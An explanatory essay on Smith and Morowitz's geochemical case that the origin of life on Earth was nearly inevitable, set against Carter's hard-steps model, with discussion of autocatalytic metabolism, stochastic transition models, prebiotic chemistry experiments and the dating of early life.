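# Smith and Morowitz's geochemical case that the origin of life was not a hard step

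## What is a hard step, and why has the origin of life been counted as one?

Abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living matter. Eric Smith and Harold Morowitz, in *The Origin and Nature of Life on Earth* (2016), argue that it was close to unavoidable on the young Earth, because living chemistry gave the planet a way to release stored chemical energy. If they are right, abiogenesis was not a "hard step", one of the very improbable events that the astrophysicist Brandon Carter, and later the economist Robin Hanson, used to explain why civilizations might be rare.

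Smith is a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center for complex systems, and Morowitz was a professor of biology at George Mason University. In their opening chapter, they name two opponents, the molecular biologists Francis Crick and Jacques Monod, who thought life was an accident. The book's implications for Carter's model are inferred from its argument.

### Carter's argument from the age of the Sun

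Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared the time evolution took to produce a scientific civilization on Earth, about 4 billion years, with the time the Sun burns hydrogen steadily, about 10 billion years. He took the second figure as the period in which Earth could stay fit for life. The two figures differ by a factor of only about two, although nothing obvious connects the complexity of living systems, which makes evolution slow, with the weakness of gravity, which makes the Sun burn slowly.

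Carter had no biological basis for estimating how long intelligent observers typically take to evolve on a planet like Earth, so he considered three possibilities. If the typical time were far shorter than the Sun's lifetime, say 100 million years, observers should appear on young planets, and Carter could think of no reason why humans should have arrived billions of years later. A typical time close to the Sun's lifetime would be a coincidence, so he set that possibility aside unless strong evidence emerged against the other two. The third possibility is that the typical time is far longer than the Sun's lifetime. On most planets, the star would then burn out before observers evolved, and observers would exist only on the few planets where evolution went unusually fast. Because extreme luck is rarer than moderate luck, most of these observers would appear fairly late in their star's life,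 roughly as humans did.

Carter concluded that our evolution was improbable in the time available and that civilizations like ours are exceedingly rare. The weak point in his argument is the claim that nothing could have delayed our evolution. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) dispute this claim in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Their main example of a delay is the slow rise of oxygen.

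The argument depends on a selection effect, a bias that comes from the way evidence reaches the observer. In Carter's illustration, a farmer who is losing wheat from his barn sets a trap and catches a mouse. This doesn't show that mice are to blame rather than rats, because the trap is too small to catch a rat. Carter thought that life on Earth was the same kind of evidence. Any planet where someone asks how common life is must already have life, so finding it here cannot tell us whether it is common or almost unique. Crick had made the same point in 1981, and suggested calling the mistaken inference "the statistical fallacy".

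*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarizes two papers by Whitmire, who does not accept this. He holds that we should assess evidence as if we did not yet have it. Before life began, Earth was one of many similar lifeless planets, so he thinks what happened here is evidence about all of them. But we are looking at Earth because it produced us, and a planet that stayed lifeless could not have been in the sample. Carter's point therefore seems right, though it only removes a reason to think abiogenesis is easy and does not show that it is hard.

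### Easy steps, hard steps and their timing

Carter modeled evolution as a series of required steps, each with some chance of happening per unit of time. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, used a die to explain that whether a step is easy or hard depends on the number of throws available. Two sixes in a row take 42 throws on average. A player with 300 throws is almost certain to get them. A player with only a dozen throws has about a 24 percent chance, and Carter would call the double six a hard step for that player.

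In the biological case, the habitable window is the time during which a planet can support the evolution of intelligent life. An easy step is an event that intelligent life requires and whose expected waiting time is short compared with that window. A hard step is also required, but its expected waiting time is much longer than the window. The expected wait in the die example, 42 throws, is only three and a half times a dozen, but the expected wait for a biological step could be a thousand or a million times the window. Wings evolved in only a few lineages, which suggests that they are fairly difficult to evolve, but they do not count as a hard step because humans evolved without them.

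The mathematics is short. If a step has an expected waiting time *a*, the chance that it has happened by time *t* is 1 − e^(−t/a), which is very nearly t/a as long as *t* is much smaller than *a*. When *n* hard steps all have to happen, these small chances multiply, so that

chance of finishing by time t ≈ C × tⁿ

where C is a tiny constant that depends on how difficult the steps are and on whether they must come in a fixed order. With six hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance of success by 2⁶, or 64. Easy steps affect the result only through the time they use up.

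On the rare planets that complete all *n* hard steps, the *r*-th step falls on average r/(n + 1) of the way through the window, however difficult each step is. A hard step is about as likely to happen in one million-year stretch as in any other, so making it ten times harder lowers its chance equally in every stretch. Fewer planets succeed, but the timing on those that do stays the same. The steps behave like *n* points dropped at random on a line, which divide it into n + 1 pieces of equal average length. The last piece is the time left after the final step.

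If a planet has 6 billion years to complete two hard steps in a fixed order, and their expected waits are 100 billion and 10,000 billion years, its chance of completing both is about 1 in 55,000. On the planets that complete both, the steps occur on average after 2 billion and 4 billion years, although one is a hundred times harder than the other. With six hard steps in the same window, the average spacing is 6/7 of a billion years, or about 0.86 billion.

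Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that cancer researchers have had the same mathematical model since 1953. A human cancer typically needs six or seven mutations in a single cell, each unlikely within a lifetime, and the timing of cancers follows the power law. This is good evidence that the formula describes processes of this kind, but it cannot show that evolution is one of them, because cancer researchers have many patients to count and there is only one known inhabited planet.

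The time left at the end gives an estimate of *n*. In 1983 Carter believed that Earth had about as much time ahead of it as behind it. That much remaining time implies few hard steps, so he settled on one or two. This surprised him because he had expected many more. Later climate studies suggested that the brightening Sun will make Earth too hot in about 1 billion years. That would shorten the window to about 6 billion years, five-sixths of which have passed, and by 2007 Carter put *n* between four and eight, with six as perhaps the best fit. For the four steps between the origin of life and human civilization, he used transitions that the paleontologist J. William Schopf had identified in the fossil record. The table compares their dates with the averages from the formula, counting from the formation of Earth 4.6 billion years ago.

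| Carter's candidate | Average date in the model (billion years after Earth formed) | Date in the record (billion years after Earth formed) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 0.9 | too early to date |
| Cyanobacteria (bacteria that release oxygen) | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Eukaryotes (cells with nuclei) | 2.6 | 2.1 to 2.8 |
| Sexual reproduction | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Large multicellular animals | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Human civilization | 5.1 | 4.6 |

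The match, which Carter regarded as supporting evidence, supports the model only weakly, because Carter knew the dates when he chose the events. The scatter around each average is also about as large as the gap between one step and the next, so quite different dates would fit the model too.

### How the origin of life got onto the list

When Carter first suggested candidates for hard steps in 1983, he named the establishment of the genetic code (the rules cells use to translate DNA and RNA sequences into proteins) and the "final breakthrough in cerebral development". He offered both as examples and gave no biochemical argument for either.

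In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed that a hard step should have happened only once in the history of life, and that an intelligent species should be impossible without it. It should also involve many genes, since such a trait is unlikely to disappear from a lineage without leaving traces. Abiogenesis is an obvious candidate, because all known organisms share an ancestor and nothing else could have evolved without abiogenesis. Mills and colleagues compared eight lists of hard steps published since 1983 and found that only abiogenesis and the appearance of *Homo sapiens* were on all of them. Eukaryotic cells were on six, photosynthesis that releases oxygen on five and complex multicellular life on four. Abiogenesis is also among Hanson's nine steps from dead matter to the colonization of space, which Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) set out in *Algorithmic bottlenecks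 in evolution*.

The agreement among the eight lists is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they apply similar criteria to the history of one planet and so are not independent. A single surviving lineage also doesn't prove that life started only once, since the first organisms could have crowded out any later ones.

Hanson and colleagues see a separate reason for suspicion in the enormous complexity of even the simplest and earliest known organisms. They think this complexity may point to hard steps that took place before life reached Earth.

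Prokopenko and colleagues make a more specific case about the genetic code. They accept that fairly well understood physical processes can make chemistry more complex, but they think the step from chemistry to a code is difficult. A cell reads its genes with molecular machinery such as the ribosome, which assembles proteins. The code is useless without this machinery, but the instructions for building the machinery are in the genes, written in the same code. Prokopenko and colleagues therefore argue that the code and the machinery had to become established together, along with feedback that kept the pair stable despite errors. They conjecture that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads to such a system.

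The circularity certainly exists in modern cells. It is less clear how severe it was at the beginning, when crude, unreliable translation might have been good enough. The argument also doesn't include an estimate of how long the code would be expected to take to arise, so it can't show whether the code was a hard step in Carter's sense or a complicated but easy one.

### Where an easy origin leaves Carter's positions

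By 2007 Carter himself had doubts about whether the origin of life was a hard step. Hard steps should lie most of a billion years apart, and evidence was growing that life appeared on Earth sooner than that once conditions allowed. One response was to call abiogenesis easy and count five hard steps. But the physicist Paul Davies had suggested that life began on Mars, where conditions were favorable earlier, and reached Earth on meteorites, and Carter found this plausible too. The extra time on Mars would allow the origin of life to be hard, for a total of six hard steps. Even if life began on Earth, its early start doesn't settle whether its origin was easy, because, as *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) points out, observers can only look back on histories in which every hard step happened early enough.

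Carter sorted the possible opinions into three positions:

- **B:** even the most primitive life required one or more hard steps, so life of every kind is very rare.
- **A-minus:** primitive life arises wherever it can, but at least one later step is hard. Microbes may be common, while intelligent life is very rare.
- **A-plus:** no step is hard, and intelligent life also arises wherever it can.

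The coincidence with the Sun's lifetime counts only against A-plus, because it implies that at least one step was hard but not which one. If Smith and Morowitz are right, B is false, and both A-minus and A-plus remain possible. Anyone who accepts both their chemistry and Carter's 1983 argument must therefore accept A-minus, in which at least one hard step came after the origin of life.

However, Carter counted the genetic code as part of the origin of life, so Smith and Morowitz's claim excludes B only if it extends to the code. They think predictability played its largest role in the earliest stages, when the basic chemistry of metabolism took shape. They call the emergence of translation by ribosomes the most enigmatic of the later transitions and acknowledge that much about its intermediate stages is unknown. One could agree with them that the early Earth was bound to produce a metabolism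 and still believe, as Carter suggested in 1983, that the code was a hard step.

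## How do Smith and Morowitz argue that the early Earth was bound to produce life?

Life needs a steady supply of free energy, which is energy available to drive changes such as chemical reactions. In *Energy flow and the organization of life*, Morowitz and Smith (2007) argued that free energy from the young Earth's geochemistry also drove life into existence. Their 2016 book develops the argument in detail.

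### How the young Earth stored energy

Hydrogen is light enough to escape from a planet's atmosphere into space. Because hydrogen gives up electrons easily, its loss makes the surface more oxidizing, or richer in substances that take electrons. Earth's interior stayed reducing, or rich in substances that give electrons away. The crust separates the two and keeps them in disequilibrium, meaning that they could react and release free energy but have not yet done so.

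In Smith and Morowitz's account, movement in the mantle breaks through the barrier. Heat from radioactive elements keeps the mantle churning, which causes volcanic activity and cracks the crust. Water circulates through the hot, cracked rock and reacts with it. In these hydrothermal systems, substances whose chemical differences built up over millions of years meet at the scale of molecules, and convection keeps renewing those differences. Geologists still debate whether the early Earth had plate tectonics like today's, but volcanic heat and circulating water would be enough for the argument.

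In the 1970s, John Corliss and his collaborators, using the submersible *Alvin*, found communities thriving without sunlight around deep-sea vents. Later research showed that many microbes can live on geological sources of electrons, building themselves from one-carbon compounds, nitrogen gas, a few salts and trace metals. The energy at vents can clearly sustain organisms, but this doesn't show that it can produce them, because vent microbes already have the enzymes to use it.

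### Why heat could not release it

Substances that would release energy by reacting often don't react, because their atoms must first break or rearrange existing bonds. The energy this takes is the activation energy. For typical reactions that change the bonds in organic molecules, Smith and Morowitz put it at 0.5 electronvolts or more (the electronvolt is a unit suited to single molecules). Random thermal motion at room temperature supplies about 0.026 electronvolts. The chance that it supplies 0.5 in any one attempt is roughly

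e^(−0.5/0.026) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹

or 4 in a billion. That alone would not make a reaction slow, since a molecule in warm water gets trillions of attempts per second. But 0.5 is the bottom of the range, and the chance falls steeply as the barrier rises. At 1.5 electronvolts, a molecule would wait tens of thousands of years on average.

Hydrogen and carbon dioxide, both plentiful at deep-sea vents, are the main example in American Scientist's *The Origin of Life* (2009), an article that Morowitz and Smith wrote with the physicist James Trefil. The two gases can combine to form water and acetate, a two-carbon molecule familiar from vinegar:

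2 CO₂ + 4 H₂ → CH₃COOH + 2 H₂O

(The equation shows acetic acid, which becomes acetate when it loses a hydrogen ion in water.) The products have less free energy than the ingredients, so the reaction is thermodynamically favorable. Without a catalyst, though, it is so slow that the electrons effectively stay in the hydrogen. In their 2009 lecture slides, *The emergence of a fourth geosphere*, Morowitz, Copley and Smith make the wider point that building organic molecules releases energy in reducing surroundings. The early Earth's air, unlike today's, was not full of oxygen.

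### How a network of reactions could open a channel

Cells speed up such reactions with enzymes, but enzymes are large proteins, and a cell needs genes to make them. Trefil, Morowitz and Smith therefore looked for a network of small molecules that could catalyze its own reactions, perhaps with help from minerals in porous rock. Their preferred candidate is the reductive citric acid cycle, a loop of reactions that uses energetic electrons to build organic molecules from carbon dioxide. It is the reverse of the Krebs cycle, which our cells use to break down food. Some microbes that live without oxygen still use the reductive cycle.

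The loop matters because it can be autocatalytic, meaning its products speed up their own production. A four-carbon molecule takes up carbon dioxide until it becomes six-carbon citrate. Citrate then splits into a four-carbon molecule, which begins another round, and a two-carbon molecule, which can grow into a second four-carbon molecule. Each round can therefore double the number of four-carbon molecules, and that number keeps growing as long as they form faster than they break down or drift away.

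Trefil, Morowitz and Smith argue that early metabolism was a channel for electrons, like the one water cuts as it drains from a pond on top of a hill. Once a trickle finds a way down, it cuts a groove, more water follows, and the groove deepens. The shape of the ground near the top largely decides where the channel forms. Lightning forms in a similar way, when separated charges ionize the air and create a conducting path for more charge. By making acetate, the cycle captures only about a third of the energy available in the electrons. Reactions that turn acetate into the oils of cell membranes capture another third, and reactions that produce methane can capture the rest, so the channel could lengthen as new reactions joined it.

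In his review of Smith and Morowitz's book, the physicist Peter McClintock was not persuaded that life was needed to release the energy. Heat can drive an engine, but it can also flow straight from a hot object to a cold one, and chemical energy can likewise flow through lifeless matter. The acetate example partly answers his objection, because the direct route in that case is nearly blocked, but it covers only one of the many reactions hydrogen can undergo in hot rock.

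A more practical difficulty is that known self-catalyzing networks are notorious for making side products that dilute the useful molecules or disrupt the cycle. A primitive metabolism would have needed some feedback that suppressed these side reactions. Trefil, Morowitz and Smith acknowledged in 2009 that no one had yet demonstrated such feedback. Without it, the pond analogy fails, because the water would soak into the hillside before it cut a channel.

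### Metabolism as a record of the first chemistry

No rock preserves the first metabolic reactions, so Smith and Morowitz look for traces of them in living organisms. All biomass comes from a core network of about 125 small molecules. A species doesn't have to make all of them itself; animals, for example, get many from food. But tracing each molecule to the organism that made it reveals nearly the same network in every ecosystem.

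The citric acid cycle lies at the center of this network, and its molecules are the starting points for making all the others. In the American Scientist article, Trefil, Morowitz and Smith describe a chart that arranges molecules in layers by how many reactions separate them from the cycle. They read the layers as a rough record of the order in which the chemistry developed. Smith and Morowitz compare the core to a stable geological feature because it has stayed much the same for more than 3.5 billion years, while species and cell types have changed enormously.

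Common ancestry could explain much of this just as well. If life had begun with an accidental set of reactions, every descendant would have inherited them, and few could have survived a change to them because everything else in the cell depends on them. The resemblance between metabolism and geology is somewhat better evidence. Several researchers have noticed that the metal centers in enzymes look like metal sulfide minerals present on the early Earth, and there would be no reason to expect an arbitrary chemistry to match the local rocks. But a lucky accident at a vent would also have used the materials available there.

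The record also does not clearly show that the first metabolism was a cycle. In some organisms the citric acid reactions do not form a closed cycle, and researchers who agree that the reactions are ancient disagree about whether they formed one at first. Trefil, Morowitz and Smith favor a cycle because only a cycle can amplify itself, and because organisms without one need sophisticated adaptations to compensate.

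### A cascade of phase transitions

In a phase transition, a whole system changes from one stable kind of order to another, as when water freezes. Below the freezing point, water molecules form ice on their own because the ordered state is the stable one. Smith and Morowitz think that living order has a similar explanation, except that it lasts only while energy flows through the system. Physicists call a transition to this kind of order a non-equilibrium phase transition.

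Living matter looks extremely improbable if one considers only its arrangement at a given moment. Trefil, Morowitz and Smith drew on the physicist E. T. Jaynes's proposal to assign entropy to whole histories of change. For example, a channel down a hillside is an unlikely arrangement of soil, but if there is a pond at the top, a history in which a channel forms and drains it can be more likely than one in which the water stays there. The three researchers hoped that a full theory would make the formation of life as predictable as freezing.

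Smith and Morowitz describe the origin of life as a cascade of transitions away from a lifeless Earth, rather than a single transition that produced a cell, in *The phase transition paradigm for emergence*, the book's seventh chapter. The sixth chapter, *The emergence of a biosphere from geochemistry*, proposes an order for the stages. Minerals hosted the first reactions that turned carbon dioxide into organic molecules. Small helper molecules called cofactors, and later short chains such as RNA, took over the minerals' role, so metabolism no longer depended on the rock. Cells came relatively late, and reliable translation of genes into proteins later allowed distinct lineages to descend from parent to offspring.

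This sequence is also why Smith and Morowitz call the biosphere a "fourth geosphere", alongside the atmosphere, the hydrosphere (water) and the lithosphere (rock). Each geosphere has its characteristic chemistry, and in the biosphere energy flows continuously through the making and breaking of bonds in organic molecules. The physicist Sara Walker, reviewing their work, took the main lesson to be that life happens to a planet rather than on it.

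Smith and Morowitz's publications differ on how much of the cascade was inevitable. In 2009 Trefil, Morowitz and Smith predicted that life will appear on any planet that reproduces the conditions of the early Earth, but they defended necessity only for "a significant part of basic chemical architecture". The slides from the same year say that some steps "may have been" phase transitions. In *Emergent order in processes* (2013), Smith applied the idea to "at least some" of life's universal patterns. The book's seventh chapter makes a stronger claim, deriving the necessity of the biosphere from the cascade as a whole. The cautious version seems easier to defend, because a cascade is no more certain than its least certain stage, and it is much harder to show that the genetic code was inevitable than that the synthesis of acetate was.

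Monod, in *Chance and Necessity* (1970), treated life as largely the product of chance, and Crick called it "a happy accident, indeed nearly a miracle." Smith and Morowitz say both were influenced by the failure to create life in a laboratory or find it beyond Earth. They think this evidence does not justify Monod's and Crick's conclusion, though they concede it shows that life needs far more particular conditions than familiar states of matter do. They also think Monod generalized too far from his own specialty, the systems that regulate cells, where accident was important.

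Smith and Morowitz admit that their own position has large gaps. They can describe the historical path to life only in "sketches and suggestions", and they know of no laboratory conditions that would reproduce it. Philip Ball (2006), in *Was life inevitable?*, reported that they also lacked the theoretical tools to prove their argument. They propose that life was inevitable in the same way that freezing is, but we know freezing is inevitable because we can freeze water whenever we like, and they cannot repeat the origin of life.

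### A favored change can still be slow

Life would not necessarily appear quickly, even if Smith and Morowitz are right that a living Earth is more stable than a lifeless one. Very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point, because ice spreads only after a large enough crystal has formed by chance. Similarly, the reaction in the acetate example is favored but hardly happens, so the electrons stay stranded.

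Wu and Higgs (2012), in *The origin of life is a spatially localized stochastic transition*, show how this problem arises in autocatalytic systems. They modeled molecules that copy one another, using RNA as their example. In the simplest version, φ is the concentration of these replicators as a fraction of the maximum, and it changes at the rate

(s + kφ²)(1 − φ) − uφ

Here *s* is the rate at which replicators form spontaneously, *k* measures how well they copy each other, and *u* is the rate at which they break down. The copying term contains φ² because one molecule has to meet another to copy it.

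With values that Wu and Higgs used in their simulations (s = 0.02, k = 9, u = 1), the concentration can stay constant at about 2.5, 10 or 87 percent of the maximum. The lowest is a stable dead state, and the highest is a stable living one. Ten percent is a tipping point, below which the system falls back to the dead state and above which copying carries it to the living one. A large, well-mixed system would stay dead almost indefinitely because random fluctuations average out among so many molecules. In a small system, chance can occasionally push the concentration past 10 percent.

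The rate of such rare events falls exponentially as the system gets larger, as Gagrani and Smith (2022) note in *Action functional gradient descent algorithm for estimating escape paths in stochastic chemical reaction networks*, a paper that Eric Smith co-wrote. To a good approximation,

mean wait ≈ τ × e^B

where τ is a short time that depends on how fast the molecules react, and *B* measures the barrier between the dead state and the tipping point. How stable the living state is beyond the tipping point does not enter the formula. Raising *B* from 20 to 40 makes the wait about 500 million times longer. If the mean wait were one year at 20, it would be 485 million years at 40 and 72 billion years at 45. The last figure is more than ten times Earth's habitable window, so a modest change in the barrier can turn an easy step into a hard one.

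In *The Emergence of Life as a First-Order Phase Transition*, Mathis, Bhattacharya and Walker simulated a fixed stock of 1,000 building blocks that formed chains. Chains of seven or more units could copy themselves. The system eventually jumped to a state dominated by selection among the copiers, often after several failed starts. The waiting times followed an exponential distribution, which is also what Carter's model assumes for each step. Life could therefore have begun through a phase transition and still have been a hard step, and we cannot tell from the energy argument alone whether it was one on Earth.

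### What could have shortened the wait

The book has sections on an autocatalytic phase transition, the lightning analogy and the "escape trajectories" from one phase to another, so Smith and Morowitz clearly had this kind of transition in mind. One can piece together a reply to the waiting problem from their shorter writings and other researchers' models.

The early Earth's chemistry may have been driven so hard that no barrier to life remained. Lightning is similar: once the charge in a cloud is high enough, the air breaks down without an extraordinary fluctuation. In Wu and Higgs's equation, if *s* rises from 0.02 to about 0.032, the dead state disappears and the concentration climbs to the living state without relying on chance.

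Wu and Higgs doubt that the real world was in this condition, because replicating systems do not appear in every test tube or puddle. That is weak evidence about the early Earth, since puddles today contain oxygen and microbes that consume organic molecules, and few test tubes resemble an ancient vent. But the lightning analogy is also flawed, because charge accumulates in a cloud until it discharges, whereas hydrogen from a vent can disperse in the ocean and eventually escape to space. There is no obvious reason why the chemical drive should have kept rising until the barrier vanished.

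The planet's size would also have helped. When Wu and Higgs let molecules move only to neighboring sites, a fluctuation in one small region was enough to start the living state, which then spread across the whole surface. Over a wide range of sizes, the wait was inversely proportional to the area, because a larger surface had more places where the transition could begin. However, the wait grows exponentially with the barrier, so a billion independent sites would offset an increase of only about 21 in *B*. Wu and Higgs still considered the origin of life a rare event that might take hundreds of millions of years, or not happen at all on some large planets.

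The cascade itself is the best reply. In the example above, a single barrier of 40 takes 485 million years to cross, but two successive barriers of 20 take about one year each. Splitting a large barrier therefore shortens the wait, but most of this advantage is lost if the intermediate states usually collapse before the next transition begins.

Gagrani and Baum (2024), in *The evolution of complexity and the transition to biochemical life*, found that such a staircase is at least possible. In their models of growing molecular chains, states with longer chains could also be more stable, so the system tended to become more complex. The reaction rates did not need fine-tuning, but arbitrary rates would not work either. They also found that neither a system's rate of entropy production nor its thermodynamic efficiency directly determines whether it can evolve in this way. This complicates an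 argument that starts from the amount of available energy, because hydrogen and carbon dioxide could have supplied plenty of energy at the early vents even if the reactions there offered no staircase.

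## What evidence is there that life starts quickly?

The energy argument does not establish how long life took to begin. Chemists have tested whether the reactions of early metabolism run at a useful rate without enzymes, and the age of the oldest traces of life limits how long the process could have taken on Earth.

### Metabolic reactions without enzymes

Hydrogen and carbon dioxide hardly react on their own. Preiner, Igarashi and colleagues (2020), in *A hydrogen dependent geochemical analogue of primordial carbon and energy metabolism*, found that minerals that occur in hydrothermal vents can make them react much more readily. They heated the two gases in water to 100 °C with greigite (an iron sulfide), magnetite (an iron oxide) or awaruite (an alloy of nickel and iron), mostly at pressures of 2 to 25 bar. Within about a day the mixtures contained formate, acetate and pyruvate, which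 have one, two and three carbon atoms. The highest concentrations were 200 millimoles per liter for formate, 0.1 for acetate and 0.01 for pyruvate. Only traces formed without a mineral.

Some microbes make the same molecules by the acetyl-CoA pathway, a chain of reactions that leads from carbon dioxide to pyruvate. The experiment therefore supports Smith and Morowitz's idea that geochemistry could open a channel for electrons. It gives less support to the channel they chose, the reductive citric acid cycle, because the acetyl-CoA pathway is linear and cannot amplify itself as that cycle can.

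Yields have since risen. In their review *Shiny metal catalysts at the origin of metabolism*, Martin, Hoffmann and Schlikker (2026) report that pure nickel at 100 °C produced 0.2 millimoles of pyruvate per liter in a week, about the concentration inside growing microbes that use the pathway. In one study, the reactor's steel walls alone catalyzed the reactions. However, nobody has run a continuous-flow reactor with both hydrogen and these metals. Water constantly flushes a vent, so products may not build up there as they can in a sealed vessel.

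The hydrogen seems to have been readily available. In *Simulated early Earth geochemistry fuels a hydrogen-dependent primordial metabolism*, Helmbrecht, Reichelt and colleagues (2025) grew iron sulfides under conditions like those of the early ocean, and the minerals gave off enough hydrogen to support a methane-producing microbe. The microbe already had its enzymes, so the experiment is about the fuel for early life rather than how life began.

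The reductive citric acid cycle has been harder to reproduce. In *Metals promote sequences of the reverse Krebs cycle* (2017), Muchowska, Moran and colleagues drove 6 of its 11 reactions, in two sequences of three, using metallic iron, zinc ions and chromium ions in acidic water. By their own account in *Metabolism before enzymes?*, this took more than 4,000 experiments, and they had still not found a way to make the cycle take up carbon dioxide.

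Two years later, in *Synthesis and breakdown of universal metabolic precursors promoted by iron*, Muchowska, Varma and Moran (2019) mixed pyruvate and glyoxylate, small molecules that can form without life, with dissolved iron in oxygen-free water at 70 °C. The mixture produced nine of the 11 molecules in the citric acid cycle, some of which broke down to carbon dioxide, as they do in cells. When they added metallic iron and a source of nitrogen, four amino acids also formed.

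The simple mixture produced an impressive amount of biochemistry, but the larger molecules grew by joining pyruvate to glyoxylate instead of capturing carbon dioxide. One of the two missing molecules was citrate, which the reductive cycle splits in order to multiply. Rauscher and Moran (2022), in *Hydrogen Drives Part of the Reverse Krebs Cycle under Metal or Meteorite Catalysis*, later used hydrogen to run three consecutive steps of the reductive cycle at 5 to 60 °C, again without completing the cycle.

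The broadest results so far come from *Intermediate stages in the origin of metabolism at a phosphorylating hydrothermal vent* (Mrnjavac, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026), which examined 361 reactions that cells use to make amino acids, the bases of RNA and DNA, and cofactors. Chemists had already run 37 of them, about 10 percent, with metals and conditions found at vents. For another 106, chemists had shown the same type of reaction but not the exact one.

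Mrnjavac and colleagues also proposed phosphite, a reduced form of phosphate that occurs at some vents, as an early source of the phosphate bonds in which cells store energy. At 50 °C, with palladium as the catalyst, phosphite converted about 8 percent of the AMP into ADP, the precursor of the cell's main energy carrier, in three days. It also added phosphate to 42 percent of the amino acid serine in 18 hours. Nickel, a much more common metal, converted less than 0.01 percent of the AMP. The experiments also used more concentrated phosphite than geologists have measured in vent rocks, so it is uncertain how well this reaction would have worked on the early Earth.

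With a working catalyst, these reactions take hours or days, so none of them looks like a hard step by itself. But they don't prove that metabolism came first. *Prebiotic Reaction Networks in Water* describes the rival "genetics-first" view, in which a self-copying molecule such as RNA appeared first and natural selection produced metabolic cycles afterward. Selection might well have favored reactions that were already easy, in which case metabolism would resemble metal chemistry even if it came later.

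### Can the reactions sustain themselves?

No one has yet shown a closed metabolic cycle that amplifies itself without enzymes and suppresses its own side reactions. *Sugars to Acids via Thioesters* notes that self-amplifying cycles of any kind are rare in simple laboratory chemistry. The best-known example, the formose reaction, builds sugars from formaldehyde but produces a messy mixture.

The chemist Leslie Orgel offered a reason for this in *The Implausibility of Metabolic Cycles on the Prebiotic Earth* (2008). He argued that every reaction in a cycle needs a catalyst, and that the catalysts must be selective enough to keep molecules from leaving the cycle. He thought it very unlikely that minerals in one place would meet all these requirements. Losses compound from step to step, so in an 11-step cycle that at best doubles its molecules each round, about 94 percent of them must survive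 each step on average, or the cycle will die out.

A recent calculation shows that the problem is serious without catalysts. In *Kinetics overcome thermodynamics in primitive analogs of the reverse tricarboxylic acid cycle*, Sathyaseelan, Morgan and Savoie (2026) computed the energy barriers for the reductive citric acid cycle and its side reactions in water. The highest barrier in the cycle was about 3.2 electronvolts, far too high to overcome with the heat of warm water. Five of the cycle's reactions had faster competitors. For example, the difference in barriers implies that citrate would rearrange more than a hundred billion times faster than it would split at 75 °C. In their simulation at that temperature, with plentiful hydrogen and carbon dioxide, acetic acid made up less than a trillionth of the mixture.

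Metals could have served as catalysts on the early Earth. Experiments have shown that nickel alone can catalyze carbon dioxide fixation, several citric acid cycle reactions and the synthesis of amino acids. This considerably weakens Orgel's objection that it was reasonable to postulate one luckily catalyzed reaction, but that postulating a whole suite of them was an appeal to magic. The reactions in the 2017 experiments were also somewhat selective, favoring reductions that led to molecules in the citric acid cycle over those that led out of it.

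But Orgel's point about selectivity still stands. Martin and colleagues explain that modern cells could not use metallic nickel because it would react with too many of their molecules. A catalyst that acts so broadly makes a network easier to start but harder to keep to particular reactions. Replacing the cycle with the acetyl-CoA pathway, continuously supplied by the vent, could avoid this problem. The pathway would produce organic molecules, but the network would lose the self-amplification that was supposed to deepen the channel.

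Even a working cycle might not evolve further. In 2010, Vera Vasas, Eörs Szathmáry and Mauro Santos examined a model in which clusters of molecules grow and divide without genes, passing on only their chemical composition. They found that the clusters copied their composition too inaccurately for natural selection to preserve the better ones. Muchowska and colleagues accept that simple reaction networks can evolve only to a limited extent without a genetic mechanism, and *Approaching life in a test tube with prebiotic chemistry* lists weak selection before genes among the main arguments against a metabolic origin.

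Vasas, Szathmáry and Santos partly answered their own objection in a 2012 paper with Stuart Kauffman and Chrisantha Fernando. In their models, networks enclosed in compartments could accumulate adaptations if rare reactions created a new self-sustaining loop, which then acted somewhat like a mutated gene. Smith and Morowitz can also reply that the first stages did not need selection because the flow of energy favored certain reactions. That reply does not easily apply to the genetic code, which is hard to imagine arising without some form of selection.

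### Was the genetic code the slow part?

The experiments with metals provide little evidence about this later stage. Chemists have used metals to add phosphate to AMP and cytidine, both building blocks of RNA, but the chemists supplied those building blocks. Making RNA chains that carry information, and then a system that translates them into proteins, is a different problem.

In *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025), the physicist Robert Endres tried to measure the size of the barrier to life's origin. He estimated that a first cell would need roughly a billion bits of information. If it had 500 million years to form, chemistry would have had to gain and keep about two bits a year. Ordinary chemistry destroys order as readily as it creates it, so Endres regards the barrier as formidable even at this low rate.

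Endres's estimate relies on models of modern cells, which have had billions of years to become complicated. If natural selection began with something much simpler, most of the billion bits could have come afterward. His calculation therefore shows that a cell like today's could hardly have assembled by chance, but few researchers think one did. The calculation doesn't show how long the simplest system capable of evolving would have taken to appear.

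Mrnjavac and colleagues found some evidence that the first system with a genetic code did not need a complete set of enzymes. They compared enzymes from 953 bacteria and archaea, the two oldest branches of life, and traced 166 core metabolic enzymes back to LUCA, the last universal common ancestor. Another 127 seem to have appeared later, in one branch or the other. LUCA already had ribosomes and the genetic code, so they infer that metals in its surroundings catalyzed the reactions for which it lacked enzymes. Another possibility is that LUCA had enzymes for these reactions and its descendants replaced them. If the inference is right, the path to the genetic code was shorter than it looks from modern cells, but it could still have included a hard step.

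### How early did life appear?

Dates avoid some of this uncertainty because they cover the whole process, whatever its stages were. Minerals show that Earth had oceans about 4.4 billion years ago. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) treats microbes from western Australia, in rocks almost 3.5 billion years old, as the oldest undisputed fossils. Layered structures in Greenland may be the remains of 3.7-billion-year-old microbial mats. Abigail Allwood welcomed their discovery in 2016, but in 2018 she and her colleagues argued that deformation of the rock had produced them. Carbon in a 4.1-billion-year-old zircon crystal has an isotope ratio typical of life, but its origin is also disputed.

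Genetic evidence suggests an earlier date. In 2024, Edmund Moody and colleagues estimated that LUCA lived about 4.2 billion years ago, with a 95 percent interval from 4.09 to 4.33 billion. They compared genes that had duplicated before LUCA, and used microbial fossils and isotope records to convert the differences between the copies into time. Because LUCA had the genetic code, everything Carter included in the origin of life would have happened by then.

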